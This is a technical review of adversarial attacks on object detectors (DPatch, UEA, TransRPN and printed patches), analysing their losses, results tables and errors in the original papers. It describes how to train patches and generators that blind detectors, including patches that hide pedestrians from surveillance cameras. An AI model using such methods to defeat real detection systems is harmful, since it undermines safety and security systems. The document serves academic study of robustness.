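The loss rises if the detector misses the patch, mislabels it or draws its box badly. It also rises for every real object the detector reports, because the annotation omits those objects. In Faster R-CNN, the aim is to make the patch the only valid region of interest (RoI), meaning the only proposal the detector treats as containing an object. In YOLO, the grid cells under the patch should have high confidence and all other cells low confidence. Liu and colleagues used a 10×10 grid for YOLO instead of the usual 7×7 and report that this did not affect its overall accuracy.

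For the untargeted patch, the formula and the training procedure don't match. The formula raises the loss for the true annotation, which would require the true boxes. The procedure keeps the false annotation and sets its label to 0. Label 0 is presumably background if the numbering gives 15 to "person", the fifteenth VOC class in alphabetical order. In describing DPatch, Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, follow the procedure and lower the loss for a false annotation for both targeted and untargeted patches. Anyone reproducing the untargeted attack has to choose between the two optimisation problems.

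Although the formulas include a random shift, the main results use the default patch, which stays in the top-left corner. Liu and colleagues tested random placement separately. Their shift only moves the patch, whereas Brown and colleagues also rotated and resized theirs.

### Training takes about 200,000 iterations

Liu and colleagues trained their patches for about 200,000 iterations, roughly as many as DAG would spend on 4,800 images. One version of their paper follows a 20×20 patch with the target "tv" through training:

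| Iterations | mAP of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.01 |
| 20,000 | 63.96 |
| 40,000 | 50.19 |
| 60,000 | 37.08 |
| 80,000 | 28.20 |
| 100,000 | 19.19 |
| 120,000 | 10.42 |
| 140,000 | 2.21 |
| 160,000 | 1.70 |
| 180,000 | 1.24 |
| 200,000 | 0.98 |

In the table in the workshop paper by Liu and colleagues, the detector loses 19.8 points of mAP in the first 40,000 iterations and 22.0 in the next 40,000, and the curve flattens at 140,000. They describe the results slightly differently in the text, where they write that mAP falls fastest in the first 40,000 iterations and the patch stops improving at about 180,000. The axis of the matching graph ends at 20,000 iterations instead of 200,000, probably by mistake.

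DPatch's slow start matters to anyone who reuses the attack, because a weak result from a short run would not show that DPatch itself is weak. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes patches made with the DPatch implementation in ART, a software library of attacks, at its default settings of at most 1,000 iterations with 16 images in each batch. The original tv patch had lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only six points after 20,000 iterations, although ART's batches and learning rate may make each iteration have more effect.

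### The scores on VOC 2007, and the errors in them

Liu and colleagues presented DPatch in January 2019 at a workshop on AI safety in Honolulu. The table below gives the mAP they reported there next to the mean of the 20 class scores in the same row of their table.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101), reported | Mean of its class scores | YOLO, reported | Mean of its class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
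| None | 75.10 | 75.33 | 65.70 | 65.67 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 2.90 | 0.00 | 3.40 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.44 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 1.72 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Every patch destroys the detector's accuracy, even after the paper's errors are corrected. In the paper's own table, the untargeted patch takes Faster R-CNN to 2.90, not the 0 claimed for both detectors. The table lists 0.00 for YOLO, but seven of the 20 classes in that row score 9.10 and the row averages 3.40. Lee and Kolter quote the result as 3.4, so they either corrected it or took it from a version with the right figure.

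The targeted patch's average of 0.98 is probably right, and two of the class scores printed beside it are probably wrong. The scores at 200,000 iterations in the tv patch's training record match the main table, except that sofa is 0.00 instead of 9.09 and plant is 0.00 instead of 0.16. With the two zeros, the average is exactly 0.98. The main table also repeats the scores for dog, horse and motorbike (9.09, 0.16, 0.00) for person, plant and sheep, which looks like a copying error.

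Two versions of the DPatch paper report different clean scores for Faster R-CNN. The workshop paper gives 75.10 with ResNet-101 and 70.01 with VGG-16, while another version by Liu and colleagues gives 70.01 with ResNet-101 and 65.5 with VGG-16. The clean scores for individual classes differ too. Bottle, for example, is 61.50 in one version and 39.45 in the other. But all 60 scores under attack, for three patches on 20 classes, are identical. A detector that scores five points higher on clean images is very unlikely to get exactly the same scores under attack, so at least one set of clean scores doesn't belong with the attacked ones. The drop under attack is enormous either way, but it is uncertain which backbone it was measured on.

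Differences between the attacked rows mean little, because under the eleven-point rule one correct, top-ranked detection adds 9.09 to its class's AP and so 0.45 to mAP. The seven classes at 9.10 in YOLO's untargeted row account for 94% of its total. A handful of detections can therefore determine whether a patch leaves mAP at 1 or at 3. The tv patch's training record fits this reading, since the APs for dog and person fall gradually from 12.64 and 15.37 at 140,000 iterations to 9.09.

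The same arithmetic suggests that the detector under attack outputs more than the paper's examples show. Liu and colleagues write that a targeted patch leaves the detector able to detect only the patch, and in their four example photographs Faster R-CNN reports a single television, with a probability of 0.997 in one and 1.000 in the others. If that were its whole output on every image, no class except tv would contain any false detections, and each would score either zero or at least 9.09. Yet bus scores 0.53 and cat 0.61. A score of 0.53 means that precision for buses never exceeded about 6%, or roughly 16 false buses for each real one. These may be boxes of very low confidence, such as the patch itself listed as an unlikely bus. mAP counts such boxes but an application would discard them, which would explain why they don't appear in the photographs.

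### Target class, size and position

The target class affected the results more than anything else Liu and colleagues varied. After 200,000 training iterations, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 0.38% with a cow patch and 0.98% with a tv patch, but 24.72% with a bike patch and 33.50% with a boat patch. The drop to below 1% reported in the abstract therefore depends on choosing an effective target class.

In one version of the paper, Liu and colleagues suggest that an object's shape affects how well its patch works. A television is roughly rectangular, like a region proposal, so the detector settles on the patch quickly. A bicycle has an irregular outline, so the detector looks for it in several places and draws several boxes. Faster R-CNN did draw multiple boxes when they showed it the bike patch by itself. The cow patch is evidence against this explanation, because it is the strongest of the four even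 though a cow is no more rectangular than a boat. The differences could also come from the random noise each patch starts from, and it would take several runs per class to tell which explanation is right.

The bike patch also provides evidence on whether an attack must optimise label and box together. Its classification loss reached almost zero after about 100,000 iterations, but its box loss was still fairly high at 200,000, so the detector classified the patch as a bike without locating it well. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because real objects also lost their correct boxes and labels. Accuracy did fall by two thirds, but the tv patch did far more damage, so locating the patch well may help remove the remaining third.

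A targeted patch lowers its own class's score by adding false detections, even if it hides no objects. Under the bike patch, bike scores 0.01 while most other classes stay between 10 and 40. Suppose the patch produces one false bike, at near-certain confidence, in each of the 4,952 test images. If the test set holds 300 real bikes and the detector finds them all with slightly lower confidence, precision can't exceed 300/5,252, or 5.7%. The bike score would then be very low even though the detector had found every real bike. This can't explain lower scores in the other 19 classes, because false bikes don't affect their precision.

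Patch size hardly mattered in the test that Liu and colleagues ran. They trained cow patches of three sizes for 200,000 iterations each:

| Patch size in pixels | Share of a 500×375 photograph | mAP of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 0.2% | 0.38 |
| 40×40 | 0.9% | 0.36 |
| 80×80 | 3.4% | 0.29 |

The DPatch paper concludes that larger patches work better, but the smallest patch had already removed nearly all of the accuracy, so a larger one could remove little more. More than half of the remaining accuracy in each row of the table comes from the cow class alone. Repeating the size comparison with the bike or boat patch, where 25 to 34 points remain, would have been more informative.

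Position made almost no difference either. Faster R-CNN scored 25.14 with the patch in a fixed place and 25.51 with it in a random place. (The class scores for the fixed patch average 25.41, so the true gap may be only 0.1.) Liu and colleagues reason that the detector searches the whole image for proposals and will find the patch wherever it is. They claim that the attack works from any location, but they made this comparison with the bike patch, one of the two weak ones, which removes two thirds of the accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that the claim holds for the patches that take accuracy below 1%.

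### Regions of interest gather on the patch

Liu and colleagues explain that a 20×20 patch in the corner can hide a bus in the middle of the picture because the patch draws the detector's regions of interest (RoIs) to itself, so the detector ignores the regions that hold real objects. As evidence, they compare where the RoIs fall with and without the patch. On clean images the RoIs lie at several places across the picture, but with the patch in the top-left corner they concentrate there, at the location the false annotation marked.

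The plots show where the RoIs end up, but that isn't enough to support the account, because RoIs could gather on the patch in two ways. The patch might lower the scores of boxes around real objects, so that the RPN no longer classifies the bus as an object. Or it might leave those scores unchanged and produce so many high-scoring boxes of its own that the bus is not among the proposals, at most 300, that reach the second stage.

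The backbone limits which of these can happen. In the VGG-16 version, each RPN score depends on a window of only about 228 pixels, so a patch in the corner cannot alter the score of a box centred more than about 114 pixels from the patch's edge. It can remove a distant bus only by crowding it out. ResNet-101 has many more layers and a much wider window, so the patch could suppress the bus directly. The two versions of the paper report different clean scores, so it is unclear which case the main results represent. A plot of the bus's own objectness score, with and without the patch, would have shown whether the bus was suppressed directly or crowded out.

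YOLO predicts each box from the whole image, so the patch could directly lower the confidence of every other cell, even though there are no proposals to displace. Liu and colleagues show an example where, with a patch targeting the person class, YOLO reports a person and misses the horses in the picture. With their untargeted patch on a photograph of a bike, YOLO reports a sofa and a person, and the predicted box shrinks to a dot. That looks more like a general disruption of detection than a shift in the detector's focus to the patch.

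Lee and Kolter doubt that this explanation holds for YOLO, because a detector can match most of the false annotation by recognising the patch while still reporting every other object.

### Black-box only at the moment of use

Training a patch with DPatch requires a detector's gradients, so the attack is black-box only when the attacker pastes a finished patch into images meant for a different detector. Brown and colleagues' attack was black-box in the same sense when they trained on four classifiers and attacked a fifth. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents a stricter black-box attack, PatchBandit, which works from the scores the target returns. Its tests cover YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and YOLOS, a transformer-based detector.

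The DPatch results are remarkable in this limited sense. The patch trained on YOLO lowers Faster R-CNN's score to 1.72, and the patch trained on Faster R-CNN lowers YOLO's to 0.02. DAG's perturbations took only about three points off a Faster R-CNN model with a different backbone. YOLO also scores lower under the patch trained on Faster R-CNN than under either patch trained on YOLO itself. A perturbation normally does the most damage to the network it was fitted to, as DAG's and RAP's did. This exception suggests that the patch works through something cruder than a close fit to the gradients. Neither results table includes a random or shuffled patch. In DAG's case, that kind of control ruled out the perturbation's size as the cause.

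Both detectors were trained on VOC photographs, so these tests don't cover an attacker who also doesn't know the training data. Liu and colleagues tested that case by training a patch on COCO and applying it to detectors trained on VOC. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell to 28.00 and YOLO's to 24.34, a loss of about 63% for each. This is a serious attack for someone without the target's data, but the detectors still find many objects, whereas they find almost none when the patch is trained on VOC.

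Lee and Kolter discovered that Liu and colleagues never kept their patches' pixel values within the valid range. All of these scores, including the surprising transfer results, therefore measure how detectors respond to inputs that no real image can contain.

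## 2018 to 2019: UEA trains a network to produce the perturbations

A finished DPatch works on photographs the attacker has never seen, but the patch is plainly visible. DAG spreads small changes over the whole picture, but needs a new optimisation for each picture. UEA also changes the whole picture, but the attacker optimises in advance by training a generator on a few thousand photographs. The generator can then alter a new picture in one pass, without the detector or the true boxes and labels.

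### Two faults in DAG

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* proposes UEA to address DAG's slow computation and weak transfer to regression-based detectors. DAG took 9.3 seconds per image in the paper's test, so a ten-second clip at 25 frames a second would take about 39 minutes.

Wei and colleagues say DAG is slow because it often needs 150 to 200 iterations per image, but those numbers are only its upper limits. Its averages for detection were below 50, and in the UEA paper's example photographs it needed one iteration for a cat and 81 for a motorbike. This mistake doesn't affect the measured time of 9.3 seconds.

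The UEA paper attributes DAG's weak transfer to its loss, which acts on proposals that a regression-based detector doesn't have. But proposal-based and regression-based detectors both have a backbone, and Faster R-CNN and SSD300 often use the same one, VGG16. UEA therefore attacks the backbone's features as well as the class scores.

### The generator and its four losses

UEA's generator G is an encoder-decoder network, which compresses an image I and expands it again into an altered image G(I). A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell altered images from originals, while the generator learns to produce images that D takes for originals. Together they form a GAN. Wei and colleagues took both designs from an earlier attack on classifiers by Xiao and colleagues. The usual GAN loss is

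L_GAN = E[ log D(I) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(I))) ]

where E is the average over training images. D tries to raise this value and G to lower it. (A preprint of the UEA paper prints the second term as log D(1 − G(I)), which is probably a slip, since it would feed D the photographic negative of the altered image.)

The generator also minimises three other losses. The similarity loss is the L2 distance between the original and the altered image:

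L_sim = E[ ‖I − G(I)‖₂ ]

The class loss, L_class, is DAG's loss averaged over the training images. UEA uses only proposals scoring at least 0.7, a much stricter selection than DAG's. It also has no equivalent of DAG's active set, so proposals the detector already mislabels still contribute to the loss.

The feature loss is new. It compares the features Xₘ of the altered image at layer m with a random map Rₘ of the same size:

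L_feat = E[ Σₘ ‖ Aₘ ∘ (Xₘ − Rₘ) ‖₂ ]

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Wei and colleagues sample Rₘ once and keep it fixed during training, so the generator learns to push every picture's features towards the same meaningless pattern, using a different perturbation for each picture.

UEA applies this loss at two layers of VGG16, conv3-3 and conv4-2, the seventh and ninth of its thirteen convolutional layers. In the VGG16 versions of SSD and Faster R-CNN, every prediction depends on features that have passed through these layers. SSD makes its first set of predictions from the layer right after conv4-2, and the RPN in Faster R-CNN reads the last convolutional layer.

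Aₘ is an attention weight that concentrates the loss on objects. Wei and colleagues take the top 300 proposals, add up the scores of those that cover each pixel, divide by 300, and map the result to the grid of layer m. Suppose a pixel on a dog lies inside 60 proposals with an average score of 0.9, and a pixel on the grass lies inside 6 with an average score of 0.3. Their weights are 54/300 = 0.18 and 1.8/300 = 0.006, so the loss weights a feature difference on the dog 30 times as heavily as one on the grass.

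The weights are based on the idea that an attack needs to perturb only the foreground objects. DPatch is a counterexample, because a patch in the corner can hide objects elsewhere in the image. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) also doubt that the important pixels are where people would expect. Their attack, AFOG, learns its attention map as it runs, and in one photograph of a boat it found vulnerable pixels in the sky.

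### The L2 loss is a penalty with no hard limit

With the weights from the published paper, the full objective is

L = L_GAN + 0.05 · L_sim + 1 · L_class + 0.0001 · L_feat(conv3-3) + 0.0002 · L_feat(conv4-2)

and the generator minimises it while the discriminator maximises it. The weights on the feature loss are tiny, but they multiply the norms of very large arrays. For a 300×300 image, conv3-3 outputs a 75×75 grid with 256 values at each position, or 1.44 million values.

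This objective doesn't cap the size of the perturbation. The L2 distance is only a weighted term in the loss, so training favors a larger change whenever it lowers the other losses by more than it raises that term. For example, if a change lowers the true label's lead by 0.1 in each of 20 proposals, the class loss falls by 2. With a weight of 0.05 on the L2 distance, the distance can then grow by up to 40 before the total loss rises. An attack with an L∞ budget of 8 keeps every pixel value within 8 of the original, but UEA doesn't guarantee such a limit for any image.

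The discriminator doesn't set a limit either, because it only adds another loss, which the generator can let rise if the other losses fall by more. The attention weights apply to features, each of which depends on a window of pixels (76 across at conv4-2), and changes anywhere can lower the class loss, so the weights don't limit where pixels change.

### DAG and UEA on the same photographs

Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training photographs of VOC 2007 and got the best weights after six passes through them. They then attacked all 4,952 test photographs. Faster R-CNN had been trained on VOC 2007, and SSD300 on VOC 2007 and 2012. The table gives mAP as a fraction, so 0.70 means 70%.

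| Measure | No attack | DAG | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| mAP of SSD300 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Seconds per image | – | 9.3 | 0.01 |

UEA's score on Faster R-CNN is impressive because it equals DAG's, and DAG fits each perturbation to the individual photograph using the detector's gradients and the true labels. UEA's generator was not trained on any of the test photographs and alters each one in a single pass, so whatever it learned about Faster R-CNN's weaknesses must hold for photographs in general.

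UEA lowers mAP on SSD300 by 0.48, while DAG lowers it by only 0.04. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* says UEA also has a high success rate against YOLO, but Wei and colleagues did not test any version of YOLO.

UEA is about 930 times faster than DAG once the generator is trained. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* criticizes both as image-dependent attacks that are slow to produce adversarial examples. This is true of DAG, but the slow part of UEA is training the generator, and Wei and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

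The two attacks also affect Faster R-CNN differently. In five example photographs, DAG made the detector miss everything in two and assign wrong labels in three, while under UEA it drew no boxes in any of the five. Wei and colleagues plotted the features at the fourth block of VGG16 and found that UEA had disrupted them, which they say prevents the RPN from producing usable proposals. If so, UEA has the effect on the RPN that RAP was meant to have, without targeting the RPN's scores or offsets. SSD300 detected nothing in three of the photographs and reported wrong objects in the other two.

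### How much of the transfer comes from the feature loss

Wei and colleagues trained the generator with each attack loss alone to separate their effects. The published paper shows the results only as curves for individual classes. In these curves, the class loss alone works well on Faster R-CNN but poorly on SSD300, and adding the feature loss greatly improves the attack on SSD300. The preprint gives averages for a version of UEA without attention weights. It also reports image quality as PSNR and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The typical change per pixel value in the table is the root-mean-square change that corresponds to the PSNR.

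| Losses used | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | PSNR (decibels) | Typical change per pixel value | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss only | 0.09 | 0.48 | 33.34 | 5.5 | 0.90 |
| Feature loss only | 0.03 | 0.17 | 28.83 | 9.2 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.28 | 30.08 | 8.0 | 0.81 |

The feature loss alone does more damage to both detectors than the combination. Wei and colleagues still prefer the combination because it balances attack strength and image quality. But the losses that do more damage also change the image more, so without a comparison at equal perturbation size, this table can't show whether the feature loss finds better perturbations or only larger ones.

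In *TransRPN*, Li and colleagues came close to that test by giving all their losses the same L∞ budget. When they attacked a VGG-16 RPN, their feature loss transferred far better to SSD than their loss on the RPN's scores. The feature loss alone reduced SSD with a VGG-16 backbone to 0.06, while combining the two losses reduced it only to 0.14. They suggest that the score loss takes up part of the gradient that would otherwise go into disrupting the features. Their losses differ in form from UEA's, but the result agrees with the preprint's table. It suggests that the feature loss itself improves transfer and that DAG's class loss makes UEA transfer less well.

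Some of UEA's transfer doesn't come from the feature loss. With the class loss alone, the generator lowered SSD300's mAP from 0.68 to 0.48, which is half of the full preprint version's drop of 0.40. DAG, with nearly the same loss, lowered it by only 0.04. The generator was slightly weaker than DAG on Faster R-CNN, where it reduced mAP to 0.09 and DAG reduced it to 0.05. Perhaps the generator transfers better because it has to handle thousands of photographs, and so can't overfit to one detector's response to one picture as DAG can. It may also transfer better because its perturbations are larger, since its images had an SSIM of only 0.90, compared with 0.98 for DAG's. Scaling DAG's perturbations up to the same SSIM would help to tell these explanations apart.

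The published version of UEA lowers SSD300's mAP further than the preprint, to 0.20 instead of 0.28. Between the two versions, Wei and colleagues added attention weights, but they also raised the weights on the feature loss fivefold. The attention weights are at most 1 and usually far smaller, so some increase was needed to keep the feature loss from shrinking. The published paper doesn't give SSIM or PSNR, so it's unclear whether the attention weights improved the attack or the perturbations just grew.

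### Video, and a puzzling 0.3 seconds

Speed matters most for video, where an attacker may have to alter every frame. Wei and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and SSD300 on every frame of the 138 test clips in ImageNet VID, a collection of short clips with 30 kinds of object.

| Videos | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Under UEA | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Both detectors lose almost all their accuracy, and SSD300 loses a larger share than it did on photographs. Wei and colleagues do not explain why the attack transfers better on video. They also don't state whether they produced these videos with the generator trained on VOC photographs or with another one trained on the 759 training clips.

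Many video detectors run only on selected key frames, then carry the boxes over to the frames in between. Wei and colleagues did not attack any of these. They argue that running an image detector on every frame is at least as accurate as most of the faster methods, so an attack that defeats it should defeat them too. This argument is convincing for methods that only copy boxes from key frames, since there would be few correct boxes to copy. Other methods combine features from neighbouring frames before detecting objects, which might cancel part of a perturbation that changes from frame to frame, so an attack on these detectors would need to be tested separately.

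The table for video lists a processing time of 0.3 seconds, thirty times the 0.01 seconds in the table for images. The paper defines both as the time per image or frame and doesn't explain the difference. Most likely, 0.3 seconds is the time for one second of video, since most of the clips run at 25 or 30 frames per second and 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. This would also agree with the paper's claim that UEA can alter a 100-frame video in one second.

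If 0.3 seconds is instead the time for one frame, frame size explains only part of the increase from 0.01 seconds. A 1280×720 frame has about five times as many pixels as a 500×375 photograph, so reading and resizing the frames would have to account for another factor of six. UEA would then process about three frames per second, which is too slow to alter live video, so its description as a real-time attack depends on the 0.01-second figure. A 100-frame clip would still take only 30 seconds, compared with more than 15 minutes for DAG.

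### Faster R-CNN and SSD300 share a backbone

Wei and colleagues present the SSD300 result as evidence that UEA is a strong black-box attack. They expect it to work on many detectors because most have a feature network. But in their tests, Faster R-CNN and SSD300 both use VGG16, and the feature loss acts on layers inside VGG16. The attacker therefore knows the design of SSD300's feature network, but not SSD300's prediction layers or exact weights.

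The weights may be similar too. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that detectors often take their backbone from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two VGG16 detectors that start from the same ImageNet weights may still have similar features after each has learned to detect objects. Chow and colleagues conclude that UEA's images are likely to work on another detector with the same backbone. This is a much narrower claim than saying they work on detectors in general.

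DAG's perturbations also came from Faster R-CNN with VGG16, the backbone SSD300 uses, yet SSD300 lost only 0.04 mAP. Sharing a backbone is not enough for transfer, so UEA must be exploiting the shared part far better than DAG does. The results support the conclusion that disrupting VGG16's features disables two quite different detectors built on it, but they don't show how UEA would do against a detector with another backbone.

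Wei and colleagues could have run that test on a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone, which they say would reach an mAP of 0.73 on the clean videos, far above the two detectors they used. They left it out because they wanted to measure the drop under attack, not the detector's accuracy, and they expected an even larger drop with more advanced detectors. That expectation assumes the attack would work equally well on a different backbone.

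Chow and colleagues also state that UEA can't attack a one-stage detector directly, because its training requires an RPN. The class loss and the attention weights do require one, but the preprint's strongest variant used only the feature loss, without attention weights, and so needs no proposals. An attacker could train that variant on the backbone of SSD or YOLO.

### Feature attacks on other backbones

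Li and colleagues criticise UEA for its dependence on VGG16 and on a fixed image size. Their method, TransRPN, has no generator. It computes a new perturbation for each image in at most 20 gradient steps, and lowers the average cosine similarity between the features fₘ of the clean image and f′ₘ of the altered one at three layers:

L = ⅓ Σₘ (fₘ · f′ₘ) / (‖fₘ‖ ‖f′ₘ‖)

The value is 1 when the features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. UEA moves the features towards one chosen pattern, whereas TransRPN can move them in any direction away from the original.

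On Wei and colleagues' VOC test, TransRPN lowered Faster R-CNN to 0.04 and SSD300 to 0.26, so UEA's published score of 0.20 on SSD300 remained the lowest. The comparison did not match the sizes of the perturbations. In their more important experiment, on COCO photographs, Li and colleagues computed perturbations on RPNs with four different backbones and tried each on nine detectors. Six of the nine are enough to show the pattern:

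| Source of the perturbation | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | SSD, MobileNet | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Random noise | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 RPN | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 RPN | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
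| ResNet-101 RPN | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-152 RPN | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Perturbations from the VGG-16 RPN do the most damage to SSD when SSD also has a VGG-16 backbone, as in UEA's test. SSD then keeps about 15% of its accuracy, compared with 38% with ResNet-50 and 32% with MobileNet. Testing only on a shared backbone would therefore have made this attack look more effective against SSD than it generally is. The attack still works across backbones, and it does as much damage to YOLOv3 with MobileNet as to SSD with VGG-16.

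The ResNet rows fit less well with the idea that a shared backbone explains transfer. SSD with ResNet-50 scores 0.31 under perturbations from the ResNet-50 RPN, the same as under perturbations from ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Perturbations from VGG-16 lower its score far more, so the choice of source network mattered more here than its similarity to the target. Li and colleagues suspect that ResNet's skip connections, which carry features past some of the layers, make its gradients less general.

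Wei and colleagues may thus have had two advantages, because VGG16 was both the target's backbone and the best of these four sources. UEA could well transfer to other backbones, since it and TransRPN disrupt similar layers of VGG16. But Li and colleagues' experiments used TransRPN, which has a different loss and optimiser, so they suggest this but don't prove it.

Perturbations computed on a classifier can also work against detectors. Li and colleagues tested DR, an attack by Lu and colleagues that computes its perturbations on an ImageNet classifier. On 224×224 images, DR lowered the accuracy of SSD with VGG-16 from 0.23 to 0.08 and that of YOLOv3 from 0.18 to 0.06, although it took 1,000 iterations per image. It was less effective on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-152, whose accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Even without an attack, all of these detectors were much less accurate on small images.

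*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) offers an explanation for results like these. Networks with different architectures, training data and tasks extract very similar features in their middle layers, and a generator can learn to disrupt those features. The two layers UEA targets are in the middle of VGG16. If this explanation is right, UEA's perturbations would work on other backbones to the extent that those networks have learned similar features.

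All nine of Li and colleagues' detectors are convolutional networks. Newer detectors often use transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of the image to one another. Yahn and colleagues report that attacks computed on a substitute model, including UEA, do poorly when the target's architecture is too different from the substitute's. They cite the paper on GHFD, another attack that computes its perturbations on Faster R-CNN, as evidence that such attacks have little effect on transformers.

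## 2019 to 2026: patches with valid pixel values and printed patches

Lee and Kolter found that Liu and colleagues had not clipped DPatch's colour values to the valid range. They then repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with and without clipping, and designed a stronger patch that works within that range.

### DPatch with and without clipping

They used COCO photographs at 416×416 pixels, trained each patch for 300,000 iterations and kept the best of five runs. In the unclipped test, a 120×120 patch stayed in the top-left corner. In the clipped test, the patch could appear anywhere, and its size, angle and brightness varied at random. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for three confidence thresholds.

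| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | New patch, unclipped | New patch, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 39.6 | 0.25 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 34.7 | 0.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 26.8 | 0.05 | 7.2 |

The clipped DPatch leaves YOLOv3 with about 70% of its accuracy, and Lee and Kolter judge it only marginally more effective than a random image. The clipped patch, which someone could display, therefore doesn't reproduce the near-total collapse that Liu and colleagues reported in 2018. Clipping may not explain the whole difference, because the clipped patch also had to work in any position and at several sizes. Testing a clipped patch in a fixed corner would have separated the two effects.

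Lee and Kolter summarise their result as a drop from 55.4 to single digits, but those two figures come from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.001 the score falls from 55.4 to 13.8, and at 0.5 it falls from 40.9 to 7.2. The new patch removes at least three quarters of the detector's accuracy in both cases.

### Why DPatch's loss can fall while the detector still works

DPatch lowers the detector's loss for a false annotation that lists only the patch. Lee and Kolter raise the loss for the true annotation instead. This is the objective that Liu and colleagues wrote down for their untargeted patch but did not follow in their training procedure. They apply the basic iterative method to the patch P:

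P ← clip( P + α · sign( ∇_P J( A(P, x, t), y ) ) )

As before, J is the loss and α is the step size. The photograph is x, y is the list of its true labels and boxes, and A applies a random transformation t to the patch and pastes it into x.

Suppose a photograph shows three dogs. DPatch's annotation contains only the patch, assigned to a single grid cell, which contributes errors in objectness, class and box position. The dogs aren't in the annotation, so detecting them adds only an objectness error. Once YOLOv3 recognises the patch, most of the loss is gone, and the detector can still find all three dogs. Lee and Kolter often saw the detector report the patch at high confidence alongside the other objects. Under the true annotation, each dog contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses all of them.

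Some of the drop in mAP under the new patch may not come from suppressing objects. The patch developed zebra-like stripes during training, and at the 0.001 threshold zebra had the lowest score of any class, 1.27. YOLOv3 probably detects the patch as a zebra in many photographs, which would lower the zebra score just as false bike detections can lower the bike score under DPatch. The patch also covers up to 8% of the image at a random position, so it sometimes blocks an object from view.

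### Averaging over transformations

Drawing a new transformation at every step is called expectation over transformation. The technique comes from Athalye and colleagues, and Brown and colleagues also used it for their toaster patch. Without it, the attack can produce a pattern that depends on exactly how its pixels line up with the detector's filters, and rotating the patch a few degrees would make it fail.

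It isn't obvious which transformations to include. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a YOLOv3 car detector for aerial images. They trained some patches with changes of angle, size and colour only, and others with simulated rain, snow and fog as well. They conclude that the weather effects don't help, because adding them reduced the average drop in objectness scores from 73% to 54% for a patch on the car's roof. But the weather-trained patches lowered the detector's mAP more in all three placements tested. On the roof, mAP was 4.10 with the weather-trained patch and 5.98 with the other. A patch can evidently lower objectness less on average and still cause more detection errors.

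### Patches that cover the object

A patch on the object itself can fool a detector more easily, since it replaces part of what the detector has to recognise. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) trained a patch to hide people from YOLOv2. People differ in clothing, build and pose, unlike stop signs, the usual target of earlier work, which all look alike. The researchers therefore trained the patch on many photographs of pedestrians from the Inria dataset, pasting it onto the middle of each person.

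An attacker can lower YOLOv2's objectness score, its score for "person", or the product of the two. Thys and colleagues trained a patch for each option and measured recall at a fixed confidence threshold of about 0.4:

| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.58 |
| Trained to lower the product of both scores | 39.31 |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46 |

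Recall without a patch is 100% by construction, because the list of people to find is the detector's own output. The other figures therefore give the share of YOLOv2's original detections that remain. Covering people with noise removes 13% of these detections, so most of the best patch's effect comes from its pattern.

Lowering the class score alone does little more than noise. It tends to make the detector report the person as some other object. One patch trained on the product of the scores ended up looking like a teddy bear, a class in the COCO data used to train YOLOv2. Thys and colleagues point out that such a patch would transfer poorly to a detector without a teddy bear class.

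The best patch failed mainly when it was off-centre on the person, probably because it was always centred during training. It also worked poorly on Faster R-CNN. An attacker has to put this kind of patch on every object they want to hide, in roughly the right place.

### Patches that act from a distance

A contextual patch hides an object without touching it, because a detector's score for one place also depends on the surroundings. DPatch and Lee and Kolter's patch are both meant to affect objects they don't touch, but mAP doesn't show how well they do this, since it also counts false detections on the patch.

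Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, put a 100×100 patch, less than 6% of the image, near the top-left corner and excluded false detections on the patch from their evaluation. For each class in VOC 2007, they kept only photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. The attack lowers only the class probability at the grid cells that contain the target objects and leaves objectness alone.

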